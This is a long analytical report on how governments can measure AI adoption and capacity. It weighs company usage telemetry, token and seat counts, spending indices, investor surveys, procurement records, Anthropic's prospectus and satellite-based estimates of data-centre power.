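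Microsoft estimates the share of each country's working-age people who use AI. It starts with telemetry from its own products and adjusts for population, internet access and devices the telemetry does not cover. Governments want this kind of figure, but it depends heavily on the adjustments, and nobody outside Microsoft can redo them without the telemetry. Anthropic offers some corroboration on patterns of use, noting that both companies found educational use more common in poorer countries and leisure use more common in richer ones.

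Adding the AI companies' figures together would not give a national total, because their customers overlap. Costa cites a January 2026 survey by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that invests in OpenAI, in which 81% of 100 executives at very large companies said they used models from three or more families. In another panel, of about 1,000 companies, about 85% used OpenAI's models and about 55% used Anthropic's, so at least roughly 40% used both.

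Outsiders can reuse much of this material. *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) offers the Signals data under a licence that lets anyone share and adapt it. An economist could also try OpenAI's published labelling instructions on other conversations, but she could not rerun them on the ChatGPT messages themselves. She also could not check a claim about the number of weekly users, because the first version of Signals contained only shares and rankings. She would need the company's cooperation, or a law that makes it publish user numbers.

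Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR used roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May to study their own questions. Anthropic had a contractual right to review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but the researchers could publish findings that were inconvenient for the company. The Stanford group found that more than half of conversations involved consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves.

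The researchers still never saw a conversation. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and they received categories and percentages. They first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that leans towards casual and creative use, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic. Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described ways around its safeguards, which affected less than 5% of each study. By the tests of independence set out earlier, this is a real improvement on a company report but not yet a replication, because the researchers chose the measure and largely controlled publication, while Anthropic kept the data and its model did the labelling.

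### Users, seats, requests and tokens

Companies like to announce a single large number, and the choice of unit can decide how large it is.

An active user is someone who used the product at least once in some period. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* counts adults active in the previous seven days. Microsoft's dashboard for business customers counts anyone who took one intentional action with its Copilot assistant in the previous 28 days, according to *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026). If 100 people each used an assistant once every four weeks, on days spread evenly, a 28-day window would count all 100 and a seven-day window would count about 25.

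An account is a registration. One person can have several, and colleagues can share one. A seat is a licence that an employer has bought, whether or not anyone uses it. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reported more than 7 million workplace seats, which measures sales and is weak evidence of use.

A request is one call to a model. A token is a unit of text that a model processes, usually a short word or part of one. Requests and tokens measure the volume of computing work, and as software agents have spread, they have become a less reliable guide to the number of people using AI. An agent can call a model dozens of times to finish a task that a person assigned in one sentence. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that by June 2026, Codex produced 64% of the output tokens that enterprise customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined.

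A hypothetical company has 1,000 active users. In the first year, each sends ten chat requests a day for 20 working days a month, and each request uses 1,000 tokens. That makes 200,000 requests and 200 million tokens a month. In the second year, their chat use stays the same, but 100 of them each also give a coding agent three tasks a day. The agent makes 60 requests per task, and each request uses 5,000 tokens.

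| Monthly count | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| Prompts written by people | 200,000 | 206,000 | up 3% |
| Requests to the model | 200,000 | 560,000 | 2.8 times |
| Tokens | 200 million | 2 billion | 10 times |

The company could truthfully report tenfold growth or no growth, depending on which measure it used. A tenth of the users account for nine-tenths of the tokens. Even counting requests would miss most of the change, because the agent's requests are longer.

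Message counts can be a misleading measure of how much work people delegate to AI. In Anthropic's June data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that did so in Claude Code, its coding agent, contained one human prompt. If people moved their blog writing from chat to Claude Code, they would send far fewer messages while delegating more.

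Token counts are a better but still rough measure of intensity. Conversations about building an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, and a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many. Token counts also cannot be used to measure the value of the work. Tasks from better-paid occupations generally use more tokens, but pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about one-twentieth as many tokens.

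OpenAI uses tokens to compare companies in two reports. *Introducing B2B Signals* found that leading firms used 3.5 times as much "intelligence" per worker as typical firms, and that the number of messages explained only 36% of the gap. *How enterprises put AI to work* later found that the top 10% of firms used 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms. The gap has probably widened, but the per-worker and per-active-user figures may not have the same denominator, in which case the two numbers would not be a reliable measure of the trend.

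A company that buys from several developers has the same problem on a smaller scale. Costa finds that each developer's administrative console defines its measures differently, so customers have to build their own systems to combine them. Microsoft has a more informative scheme than its headline count. It classes people as habitual users if they used Copilot in at least nine of the past 12 weeks, and as power users if they also average 15 or more actions a week. If Microsoft published the number of people in each class, a government would learn much more than it could from a single total.

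### Panels and routing services

Some usage data comes from companies that do not build the models. Web-traffic and app panels track browsing or app use in a sample of people and scale the results up to a population. Their main advantage is that they can measure ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in the same way. They usually record visits and time spent but not what people asked, and they miss the use of models inside other software or by agents. As AI moves out of the browser, a traffic panel could show flat use while total use climbs.

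Workplace monitoring software records more of the working day. Young cites figures from ActivTrak, which sells such software, showing that 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, or under 24 minutes in a 40-hour week. In a separate analysis of more than 120,000 workers, 82% of AI users kept using the tools from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% made them a consistent part of their work.

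These figures are hard to reconcile with workers' own answers in the Real-Time Population Survey. In that survey, 39% of workers had used generative AI in the past week, and it took up 6.3% of all work hours. If those workers accounted for nearly all of that time, they used AI for about 16% of their hours on average. For ActivTrak's finding to hold among the same people, the heavier 43% of users would have to spend more than a third of their working time with AI. Some do, but probably not that many. Either figure could be far from the truth. People may overestimate their use, and monitoring software may miss AI built into other programs. ActivTrak's data also come only from employers that choose to monitor their staff, and its count of AI users may include people who use the tools less than weekly.

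Model-routing services such as OpenRouter give software developers access to many companies' models through one connection. They can count the tokens sent to each model, so their data quickly shows shifts from one model to another. But their customers want to switch models easily, which is not typical, and large companies with direct contracts do not appear in the data. A few applications that use many tokens can also change the rankings. Routing data is therefore good evidence that some software developers are trying a new model, but poor evidence of the model's market share.

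### What public code shows

Unlike panels and developer reports, public code repositories let anyone inspect the work itself. GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, records the author and date of each batch of edits. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of more than 30 million Python contributions by about 160,000 developers. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise code written with substantial AI help, and estimated that such code made up about a third of new functions written in the United States by the end of 2024. This estimate makes the shares Google announced in 2024, which ranged from 25% to 50% depending on the unit, look plausible for the wider profession too. However, such a classifier needs retraining as models change their style, and its errors directly affect the estimate.

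Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used more direct evidence of adoption and followed the work further. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. Some agents leave visible traces. Codex puts its name at the start of the names of branches it creates, and Claude Code users often add an instruction file called CLAUDE.md. For GitHub Copilot, the researchers also had confidential usage and subscription records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

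They paired each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool. The match had a similar record of activity over the previous 12 weeks and was active on the same date one year earlier. Going back a year reduces the chance that the comparison developer was quietly using AI as well. For each week after adoption, the calculation was:

effect = (adopter's output ÷ adopter's earlier average) − (match's output ÷ match's earlier average)

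If an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 10 while her match goes from 4 to 4.4, the effect is 2.5 − 1.1 = 1.4, or 140%.

Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The gains shrank at each step from commits to finished software.

| Measure of output | Cumulative effect of all three generations |
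|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times (up 180%) |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times (up 50%) |
| Releases | 1.3 times (up 30%) |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. People still have to review the changes, combine them and decide what to release, so more code helps less and less unless that work speeds up too. Chen and Stratton found the same bottleneck in code review inside companies. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

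The design is careful for a study without random assignment. The main danger is that people adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would make the tool look better than it is. Requiring the matches to be active on the same date helps, as does a test with two non-AI coding tools, which showed very small effects. But the study's estimate for autocomplete is 36%, compared with 26% in earlier field experiments on the same tool, so some bias may remain.

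The 180% is also easy to misread. It is an average of individual percentage changes, so occasional programmers count as much as prolific ones. In an example from the paper, one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110. The average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. (The paper puts this second figure at 5%, apparently because it divides the average gain by the two developers' total output.)

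The 180% and the 30% also describe different groups of people. To calculate a percentage change in releases, the researchers had to drop everyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption. That cut the Codex group from 41,139 developers to 3,033. It also removed anyone who published a first release because AI made it possible, so the 30% could be too low. The data covers only public repositories, so it leaves out most of the software that companies write for themselves. Outsiders could repeat the parts of the study based on public traces, but not those that rely on Microsoft's records.

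Still, this is the strongest evidence here on claims about output. Even if a company's report of a threefold rise in commits is true, a government should not expect three times as much software.

### Combining usage data with surveys

Surveys remain the better source for how many people or firms use AI, because they sample from a population that includes non-users, while usage records cover only customers. Among the users Anthropic linked to its survey, about 30% worked in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women.

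Usage records are better than surveys for measuring what people do with AI and how intensively, especially when something changes between survey rounds. But they don't show where AI matters most. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that 33.7% of 207,049 research sessions involved data analysis. In an accompanying survey, scientists ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to results than analysis. A ministry that planned its science policy from the session counts alone would put too much weight on analysis.

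The most useful improvement would be for developers to run the old and new methods on the same month of data whenever they change their labelling model or their definition of a user, and to publish both results. This would cost little. They could also publish separate series for active people, prompts written by people, and requests made by agents. Companies could do this voluntarily, but they would be more likely to all use the same definitions if they reported regularly to a statistical agency.

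## Spending, procurement and company accounts

When a business pays for AI, the payment leaves records that the developer does not control, such as a card transaction, an invoice or a public contract. The developer also records the sale in its own accounts, which it has to publish if it sells shares to the public. Governments can use these records to test many adoption claims, but the records only show what employers bought, and their employees may barely use it.

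### How card payments become an adoption rate

The best-known index of this kind comes from Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and bill-payment software. Ramp covers more than 85,000 American businesses. Its software reads the receipts and bills that customers upload, and identifies AI products from the seller's name and the individual items. A business that pays any amount for an AI product in a month counts as an adopter for that month, so a firm with one $20 subscription counts the same as a firm that spends $10 million.

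Card records show purchases that other sources miss. Costa describes a company whose $120,000 a year of AI spending did not appear on any developer's dashboard, because employees had made all the purchases on their own cards.

But the index misses free tools and employees' personal accounts, and probably much of the AI that comes bundled with other software. In 2025, for example, Google included its Gemini models in the price of Workspace, its office software, so a firm that uses Gemini this way gets no separate bill for it. The index can also overcount, because a forgotten subscription that renews every month keeps a firm in the count even if nobody logs in.

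*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8% of businesses on Ramp paid for AI in October 2026. Anthropic had 44.8% of them as customers, OpenAI 40.6% and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, 6.3%. The Census Bureau's rate for the two weeks to November 1 was 25.0%. Some other surveys have found higher rates than both. In one by the consultancy McKinsey, cited in *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly uses AI, but 36% of them worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

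### Why Ramp's rate is twice the Census Bureau's

Ramp's economists have long blamed the narrow wording of the Census Bureau's old question for the undercount described in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* gives them some support. It found that in Europe, the share of firms using AI for any business purpose is on average five times the share using it in production.

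But the wider question the Bureau adopted in November 2025 raised its rate by only about seven points. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* reports that Ramp's rate was already 44.8% a month earlier. The gap between the two rates was about 35 points before the change and is about 32 points now, so the old wording explains little of it.

Ramp's customers are also unusual. Ramp describes them as "high-growth, fast-moving, tech-forward businesses" and acknowledges that most US firms are smaller than its typical customer, though software startups make up less than 10% of active customers. In September, the adoption rate was 50.0% among small businesses on Ramp, 62.5% among medium-sized ones and 65.7% among large ones. If every business in the panel were small, the overall rate would fall from 55.9% to 50.0%, which is still twice the Census rate. The mix of industries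 can't explain the gap either, because the lowest rate Ramp lists for any sector, 33.0% in accommodation and food, is above the Census rate for the whole country.

Most of the gap must therefore come from differences between firms of the same size and industry, or from Census respondents who don't report their firm's use. Both are likely. A restaurant that pays its bills through Ramp is probably keener on new software than one that doesn't, and when the index launched, Ramp (2025) called this "a fair criticism". The person who answers the Census survey may not know that colleagues use AI. The Bureau could find out how much each matters by matching its survey responses to Ramp's payment records for businesses that appear in both, and counting the firms that pay for AI but report that they don't use it.

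Until someone does this, Ramp's rate describes only Ramp's customers. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog dropped that qualification when it summarised the September figure as more than half of "all businesses" paying for AI. The trend is more useful than the level, but new customers may account for part of any change, because the panel has grown from just over 30,000 businesses in spring 2025 to more than 85,000.

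### What the amounts show

Payment records also show how much firms spend. Kharazian reports that in October, the median firm that paid for AI spent $16.32 per employee, less than the price of a $20 chatbot subscription. Among the top 1% of spenders, the median was about $10,200 per employee. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and most of these businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. A government that saw only the 56.8% figure might think the AI industry had a much broader customer base than it does.

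Figures for such a small group of firms can change a lot as late transactions arrive. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that monthly spending by the top 1% fell 9.7% in August, from $7,976 per employee to $7,205, and discussed possible causes, including price cuts and summer holidays. The index now shows $8,568 for August, above that July figure, so spending may not have fallen. Adoption rates change much less with revisions. Anthropic's rate for August has moved only from 43.8% to 43.5%.

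Spending is also a poor measure of use when prices change quickly. Some of Ramp's customers track their AI bills with a separate Ramp product. In the week ending October 23, they used 37.1% more tokens than four weeks earlier but spent only 8.9% more.

Spending data can still test claims about how companies use AI. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in the model-routing service OpenRouter, reported in *2026* (2026) that agents now account for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) tested whether AI now works around the clock without people by comparing days of the week. If it did, businesses' AI use should hold up better at weekends than their other activity. Instead, it drops sharply, just as ordinary card spending does. Both findings can be true, because an agent that a programmer starts on Tuesday and checks on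 Wednesday produces many tokens but none on Sunday. Menlo's figure is therefore better evidence that agents are heavily used than that they work unsupervised.

Payments received by AI companies provide another check. *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) tracks payments to nearly 20,000 AI businesses that sell through Stripe, a payment processor. The index compares the same businesses over time, so it does not rise just because more of them join Stripe. Their combined revenue grew 103% in the year to November 8, while the typical business grew 41%. Tedeschi cautions that the index cannot replace audited accounts, because companies also earn money outside Stripe.

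### Market shares published by investors

The two most-cited surveys of AI developers' shares of the business market come from Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. Costa, who works for an IT services company, compared their results with Ramp's data and a separate panel of about 1,000 companies. The four sources disagree, partly because they measure different things. Costa argues that the remaining differences favor each publisher's financial interest, and concludes that nobody should rely on any one of the four.

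| Source | Publisher's stake | What it measures | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, 2025 | Invests in Anthropic | Share of business spending on model APIs | 40% | 27% |
| Andreessen Horowitz, January 2026 | Invests in OpenAI | Share of very large companies with the developer's models in production | 44% | 78% |
| Ramp, October 2025 | Sells software for managing spending | Share of customers that pay the developer | 14.3% | 35.8% |
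| Panel of about 1,000 companies | None that Costa identifies | Share of companies that use the developer's models | about 55% | about 85% |

This comparison is a sensible precaution, but it is not a statistical test. It cannot separate the effect of a publisher's interest from the effect of its chosen measure, and the measures differ greatly. One company with a very large bill can raise a developer's share of spending while barely changing its share of customers. The independent panel also supports Andreessen Horowitz's finding that more companies used OpenAI.

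Newer data also makes Menlo's results look more plausible. Its 2026 report gives Anthropic 55% of API spending and OpenAI 31%. In the week ending October 23, Ramp gave Anthropic 60.5% of token spending and OpenAI 35.1%, so Menlo, an Anthropic investor, reported a smaller share for Anthropic than Ramp did. Ramp's figures four weeks earlier were 51.3% and 44.2%, so one week's figures are weak evidence. Anthropic has also led in Ramp's count of paying customers since April, when it had 34.4% to OpenAI's 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

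Investors can help their companies without falsifying anything, by choosing to publish the measure on which those companies do best. An official who sees a market share figure should therefore ask who paid for the survey and what other measures would show.

Governments can also compare successive editions of the same report. According to Costa, Menlo's 2025 survey put business spending on generative AI that year at $37 billion. The 2026 edition gives $33 billion for 2025, possibly because it counts only "deployment" spending. Menlo's 2026 total of $177 billion is 5.4 times the $33 billion figure, but 4.8 times the $37 billion one.

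### What governments can learn from their own purchases

Governments hold the contracts for the AI they buy themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts US public spending on AI-related contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024. Any such total depends on which contracts the analyst counts as AI. Contract values can also be ceilings, which give little indication of actual spending. Costa, for example, lists US Defense Department awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth "up to" $200 million each.

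US federal agencies also publish inventories of their AI uses, which should show what the purchases are for. In December 2023, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 20 of 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, but that 15 of the 20 inventories contained incomplete or inaccurate data. Britain's National Audit Office surveyed public bodies instead, and reported in March 2024 that 37% of the 87 that responded had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes each. Both reports are too old to show how much governments use AI today, but the American one is a good reason not to assume that an inventory is complete.

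In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole US government, reached agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google within 15 days. OpenAI and Anthropic charged $1 per agency, and Google charged $0.47. A contract record can confirm that an agency bought ChatGPT Enterprise for a dollar. But the agency pays the same whether ten or ten thousand employees use it, so the spending doesn't indicate the amount of use as it usually would.

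The official then looks for the purchase in the agency's inventory, which is organised by use rather than by product. If employees draft letters, summarise reports and write code with the same chatbot, the agency could record this as three uses or one, or leave it out. Unless an entry names the product or the contract, the official can't be sure it refers to this purchase.

Even a clear entry does not show how many people use the tool. The agency may have given accounts to 5,000 employees, of whom 400 logged in last month. If the tool is OpenAI's, the agency can find out by exporting user data from the administrative console, but anyone outside the agency has to ask for the number.

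AI bought in other ways is harder to trace. If the agency gets Claude through a reseller or a cloud provider, the contract may name only that company. Anthropic's records may not supply the missing information, because its analytics for customers leave out Claude Code when it runs through Amazon's cloud, according to Costa. If Gemini comes bundled with office software, there may be no separate AI purchase to find.

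Governments could fix most of this themselves. Each inventory entry could list the contract number, the name of the underlying model, the number of accounts and the number of people who used the tool in the past month. Where the agency lacks the data, its next contract could require the supplier to provide it.

### What a prospectus can settle

Until this autumn, Anthropic published no accounts, but other companies' filings already revealed some of its business. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, that named Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, 2026, none of them filed by Anthropic itself. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that a SpaceX filing revealed one of Anthropic's computing contracts, worth $1.25 billion a month.

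Anthropic filed its own prospectus on October 26 and amended it on November 2. The SEC declared the registration effective on November 18, and Anthropic priced its shares the same day (Anthropic, 2026). An effective registration does not mean that the SEC checked the numbers. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus" and that claiming otherwise is a crime. Readers rely instead on the auditors and on the penalties for misleading investors.

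The auditors' opinion in a US prospectus normally covers full financial years, while the figures for later quarters are usually unaudited. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a private research firm that draws on the amended prospectus, gives revenue of $4.6 billion for the whole of 2025 and $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic has grown so fast that most of its revenue to date came after the last full year that auditors could have examined.

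Reported revenue is still much firmer evidence than the "annualised" figures that AI companies and analysts often quote, which scale up revenue from a short recent period to a full year. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, about twice what the company earned that year, and $80 billion at the end of October 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. These numbers could all be correct for a fast-growing company, but annualising revenue means assuming that customers will keep spending at the latest rate.

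Governments can also use company accounts to check outside estimates. Menlo estimates that frontier developers receive 69% of the $177 billion that businesses spend on AI, or about $122 billion. If businesses had spent all $177 billion in the first nine months of 2026, developers other than Anthropic would have received at least $89 billion, more than two and a half times Anthropic's total revenue. That would be hard to reconcile with Menlo's finding that Anthropic leads in API spending. Menlo's total makes more sense as an annual rate, since Anthropic's $68 billion would then be about 56% of the developers' share.

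Governments comparing developers' revenue also need to check how each one counts sales through cloud marketplaces. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, notes that Anthropic counts these sales at their gross value. If a customer buys $100 of Claude through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue, while a rival that counted only what it received would report $80.

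The prospectus settles a good deal about who the customers are:

| Question | Anthropic's figures, as reported by Sacra |
|---|---|
| Does it depend on a few customers? | The five largest provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none provided more than 10% |
| How much comes from large accounts? | More than 11,900 customers, each worth at least $100,000 a year, provided 74% of revenue over 12 months |
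| How much comes from everyone else? | About 40 million smaller customers provided 26% |
| Do customers pay for access or for use? | 79% of nine-month revenue came from charges based on use, and 21% from subscriptions |

On these numbers, the large accounts spent an average of about $2.2 million over the 12 months and the small ones about $230. The company also estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of nine-month revenue, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, a figure that a company would be unlikely to disclose in a blog post.

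Company accounts also establish computing costs well. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, equal to 58% of its revenue. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. The final prospectus lists about $900.9 billion of future spending commitments, according to *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (EconoTimes, 2026). Customers had committed to far less, with $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of September. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. The spending commitments show how much growth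 the company is betting on, but not whether that growth will come. The quarterly cost combines serving customers with other uses, so it doesn't show how much computing power Anthropic used for research or for its own staff.

Other developers disclose less. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to list its shares next year, after SpaceX in June and Anthropic in November. Google's parent company has published accounts for decades, but they combine AI with much larger businesses such as search and advertising.

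Accounts don't show what customers do with AI or whether it helps them. Revenue based on use rises when customers hand over more work, but also when an agent needs more tokens to do the same work. Price cuts lower revenue for the same amount of use, and Anthropic estimated that they reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Costa describes how Uber gave coding agents to about 5,000 engineers, used up its 2026 AI budget by April, and later capped spending on the agents at $1,500 per employee per month. The bills are good evidence that engineers used the tools heavily. To learn whether Uber got more or better software for the money, someone would have to compare what its engineers produced before and after, as Chen and Stratton did for other firms.

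## Chips, electricity and data centres as evidence

A developer's accounts can show what it spent on computing, but not how much computing power the money bought. Outsiders can look for evidence of that at the data centres. AI chips turn almost all of their electricity into heat, so a large site needs rows of chillers or cooling towers, usually outdoors. It also needs backup generators and an electrical substation. Satellites can photograph all of these without the owner's consent, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* notes that massive chillers are hard to hide.

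Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research organisation combines images with permits and company statements. Air quality permits are especially useful because they list the diesel generators that a site will use for backup power. Epoch AI now covers 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, which is power for the computing equipment, excluding cooling and lighting. It estimates that its database includes 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, but the share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%.

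No single record is enough to show how much power a data centre has. Cleanview, which tracks data centre projects, reports that SpaceX's Colossus 2 site in Memphis had no power from the local utility. In May 2026 the site ran on an estimated 59 gas turbines with about 1.3 GW of capacity, which grid records would have missed. The air permit was also a poor guide because it covered 41 permanent generators that the company had not yet installed, whereas satellite images showed the turbines on site.

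Chip sales provide another check, because they include chips in buildings that nobody has found. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) describes a database of sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The database relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates, because exact sales figures are often unavailable. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that was standard a few years ago.

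### From megawatts to a training run

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is a good example because several companies have disclosed details that outsiders can compare with the images. Crusoe built the site, which has eight similar buildings. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

Where nobody has disclosed a site's power, Epoch AI starts with the cooling equipment. It identifies the type, counts the units and fans, and estimates each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products. Then:

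IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lights. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI usually assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

For Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts (MW), and settled on 147 MW. Dividing by 1.4 gives 105 MW of IT power, close to the 103 MW that Crusoe reported. Each chip draws about 1,200 watts, which Epoch AI multiplies by 1.74 to include the rest of the server and the network. That gives about 49,000 chips per building, and Crusoe has disclosed 50,000.

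Each chip can perform about 5 × 10^15 operations a second at the 8-bit precision that Epoch AI believes most frontier training uses. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the whole site at 2.02 × 10^21 operations a second, or about a million H100-equivalents. To estimate the total computation in a training run, we have to assume how much of the site the run uses, how long it lasts and what share of their peak speed the chips achieve. Satellite images show none of these. The last row of the table assumes that a run uses the whole site for 90 days at 35% of peak speed.

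| Step | Calculation | Result | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power per building | 147 MW / 1.4, adjusted to Crusoe's figure | 103 MW | 74–144 MW |
| Chips per building | 103 MW / (1,200 W × 1.74) | about 49,000 | 35,000–69,000 |
| Peak speed of the site | 8 buildings × 50,000 chips × 5 × 10^15 | 2.0 × 10^21 operations a second | 1.4–2.8 × 10^21 |
| One training run | 2.0 × 10^21 × 35% × 7.8 million seconds | 5.4 × 10^27 operations | 0.9–13 × 10^27 |

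The first three ranges use Epoch AI's finding that 80% of its IT power estimates are probably within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The disclosures about Abilene would justify narrower ranges for that site. The low end of the last range also assumes half the site, 60 days and 25% of peak speed, and the high end assumes the whole site, 120 days and 45%. The high end is about 14 times the low end. A factor of two comes from uncertainty about the hardware and a factor of seven from uncertainty about how OpenAI uses it, so better satellite images would narrow the range only a little.

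Even a range this wide is useful for some questions. Its low end is about nine times the 10^26 operations at which California's frontier AI law starts to impose duties on developers. But the estimate could not show whether OpenAI's latest run was twice as large as its previous one.

Company statements can fill some of the gaps, but they need careful reading. Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said on a September call that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was trained at Abilene, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Epoch AI's timeline shows only two of the site's eight buildings operating until late May. If the run finished before then, it had at most a quarter of the site's present capacity, or about 1.4 × 10^27 operations on the same assumptions. Magouyrk also gave a "GPU utilization" of 97.9% across Oracle's data centres. This is probably the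 share of chips allocated to customers, and using it in the formula as the share of peak speed achieved would nearly triple the result.

### How the estimates compare with later disclosures

In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling. The company's own prospectus, SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), filed in June, lists two clusters of chips already running at Colossus 2, of about 210 and 220 MW, and says the next expansion will add more than 400 MW. The filing's figure of about 1.0 GW covers Colossus 1 and 2 together. A government that relied on Musk's announcement would have credited Colossus 2 with more than twice the running capacity listed in the filing about five months later.

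| Site | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, first cluster | Chillers for about 200 MW | About 210 MW |
| Colossus 1 | 340 MW | More than 300 MW |
| Colossus 1 and 2, mid-2026 | 1.29 GW | 1.4 GW |
| Abilene, April 2026 | 0.6 GW, including cooling | 200 MW, or about 0.3 GW including cooling |

The estimates and disclosures in the first three rows are not fully independent, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses the prospectus to date and size the later clusters, so close agreement on the combined total is partly to be expected. It also interprets the 210 MW as power for the servers alone, which would make the IT power 239 MW and the chiller estimate about 16% too low. For Colossus 1, Epoch AI compares its estimate with a statement from Anthropic, which rents the site. The 1.4 GW figure comes from SpaceX's quarterly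 report, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*, and may count power differently.

Epoch AI clearly overestimated how much of the Abilene site was running. On April 17, its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put operating capacity at 0.6 GW because four buildings looked finished. Five days later, an Oracle post implied that only 200 MW was running, and Epoch AI halved its estimate and published the correction. It then moved the estimated opening of the third and fourth buildings to late May, which may still have been too early. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) cites a Crusoe press release as evidence that they were not online in June. Oracle had delivered six buildings by September 10. Epoch AI's date of November 1 for the last two rests only on the assumption that they took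 as long to finish as an earlier building.

These cases suggest that satellite images are better for measuring what a company has built than for determining when it switched the equipment on. Timing errors of a month or two matter because the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, its cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI had adjusted the model using those same cases, and the errors were larger before the adjustment, so new sites will be a better test. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much bigger errors. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model gave an unrealistic estimate of 1.5 GW.

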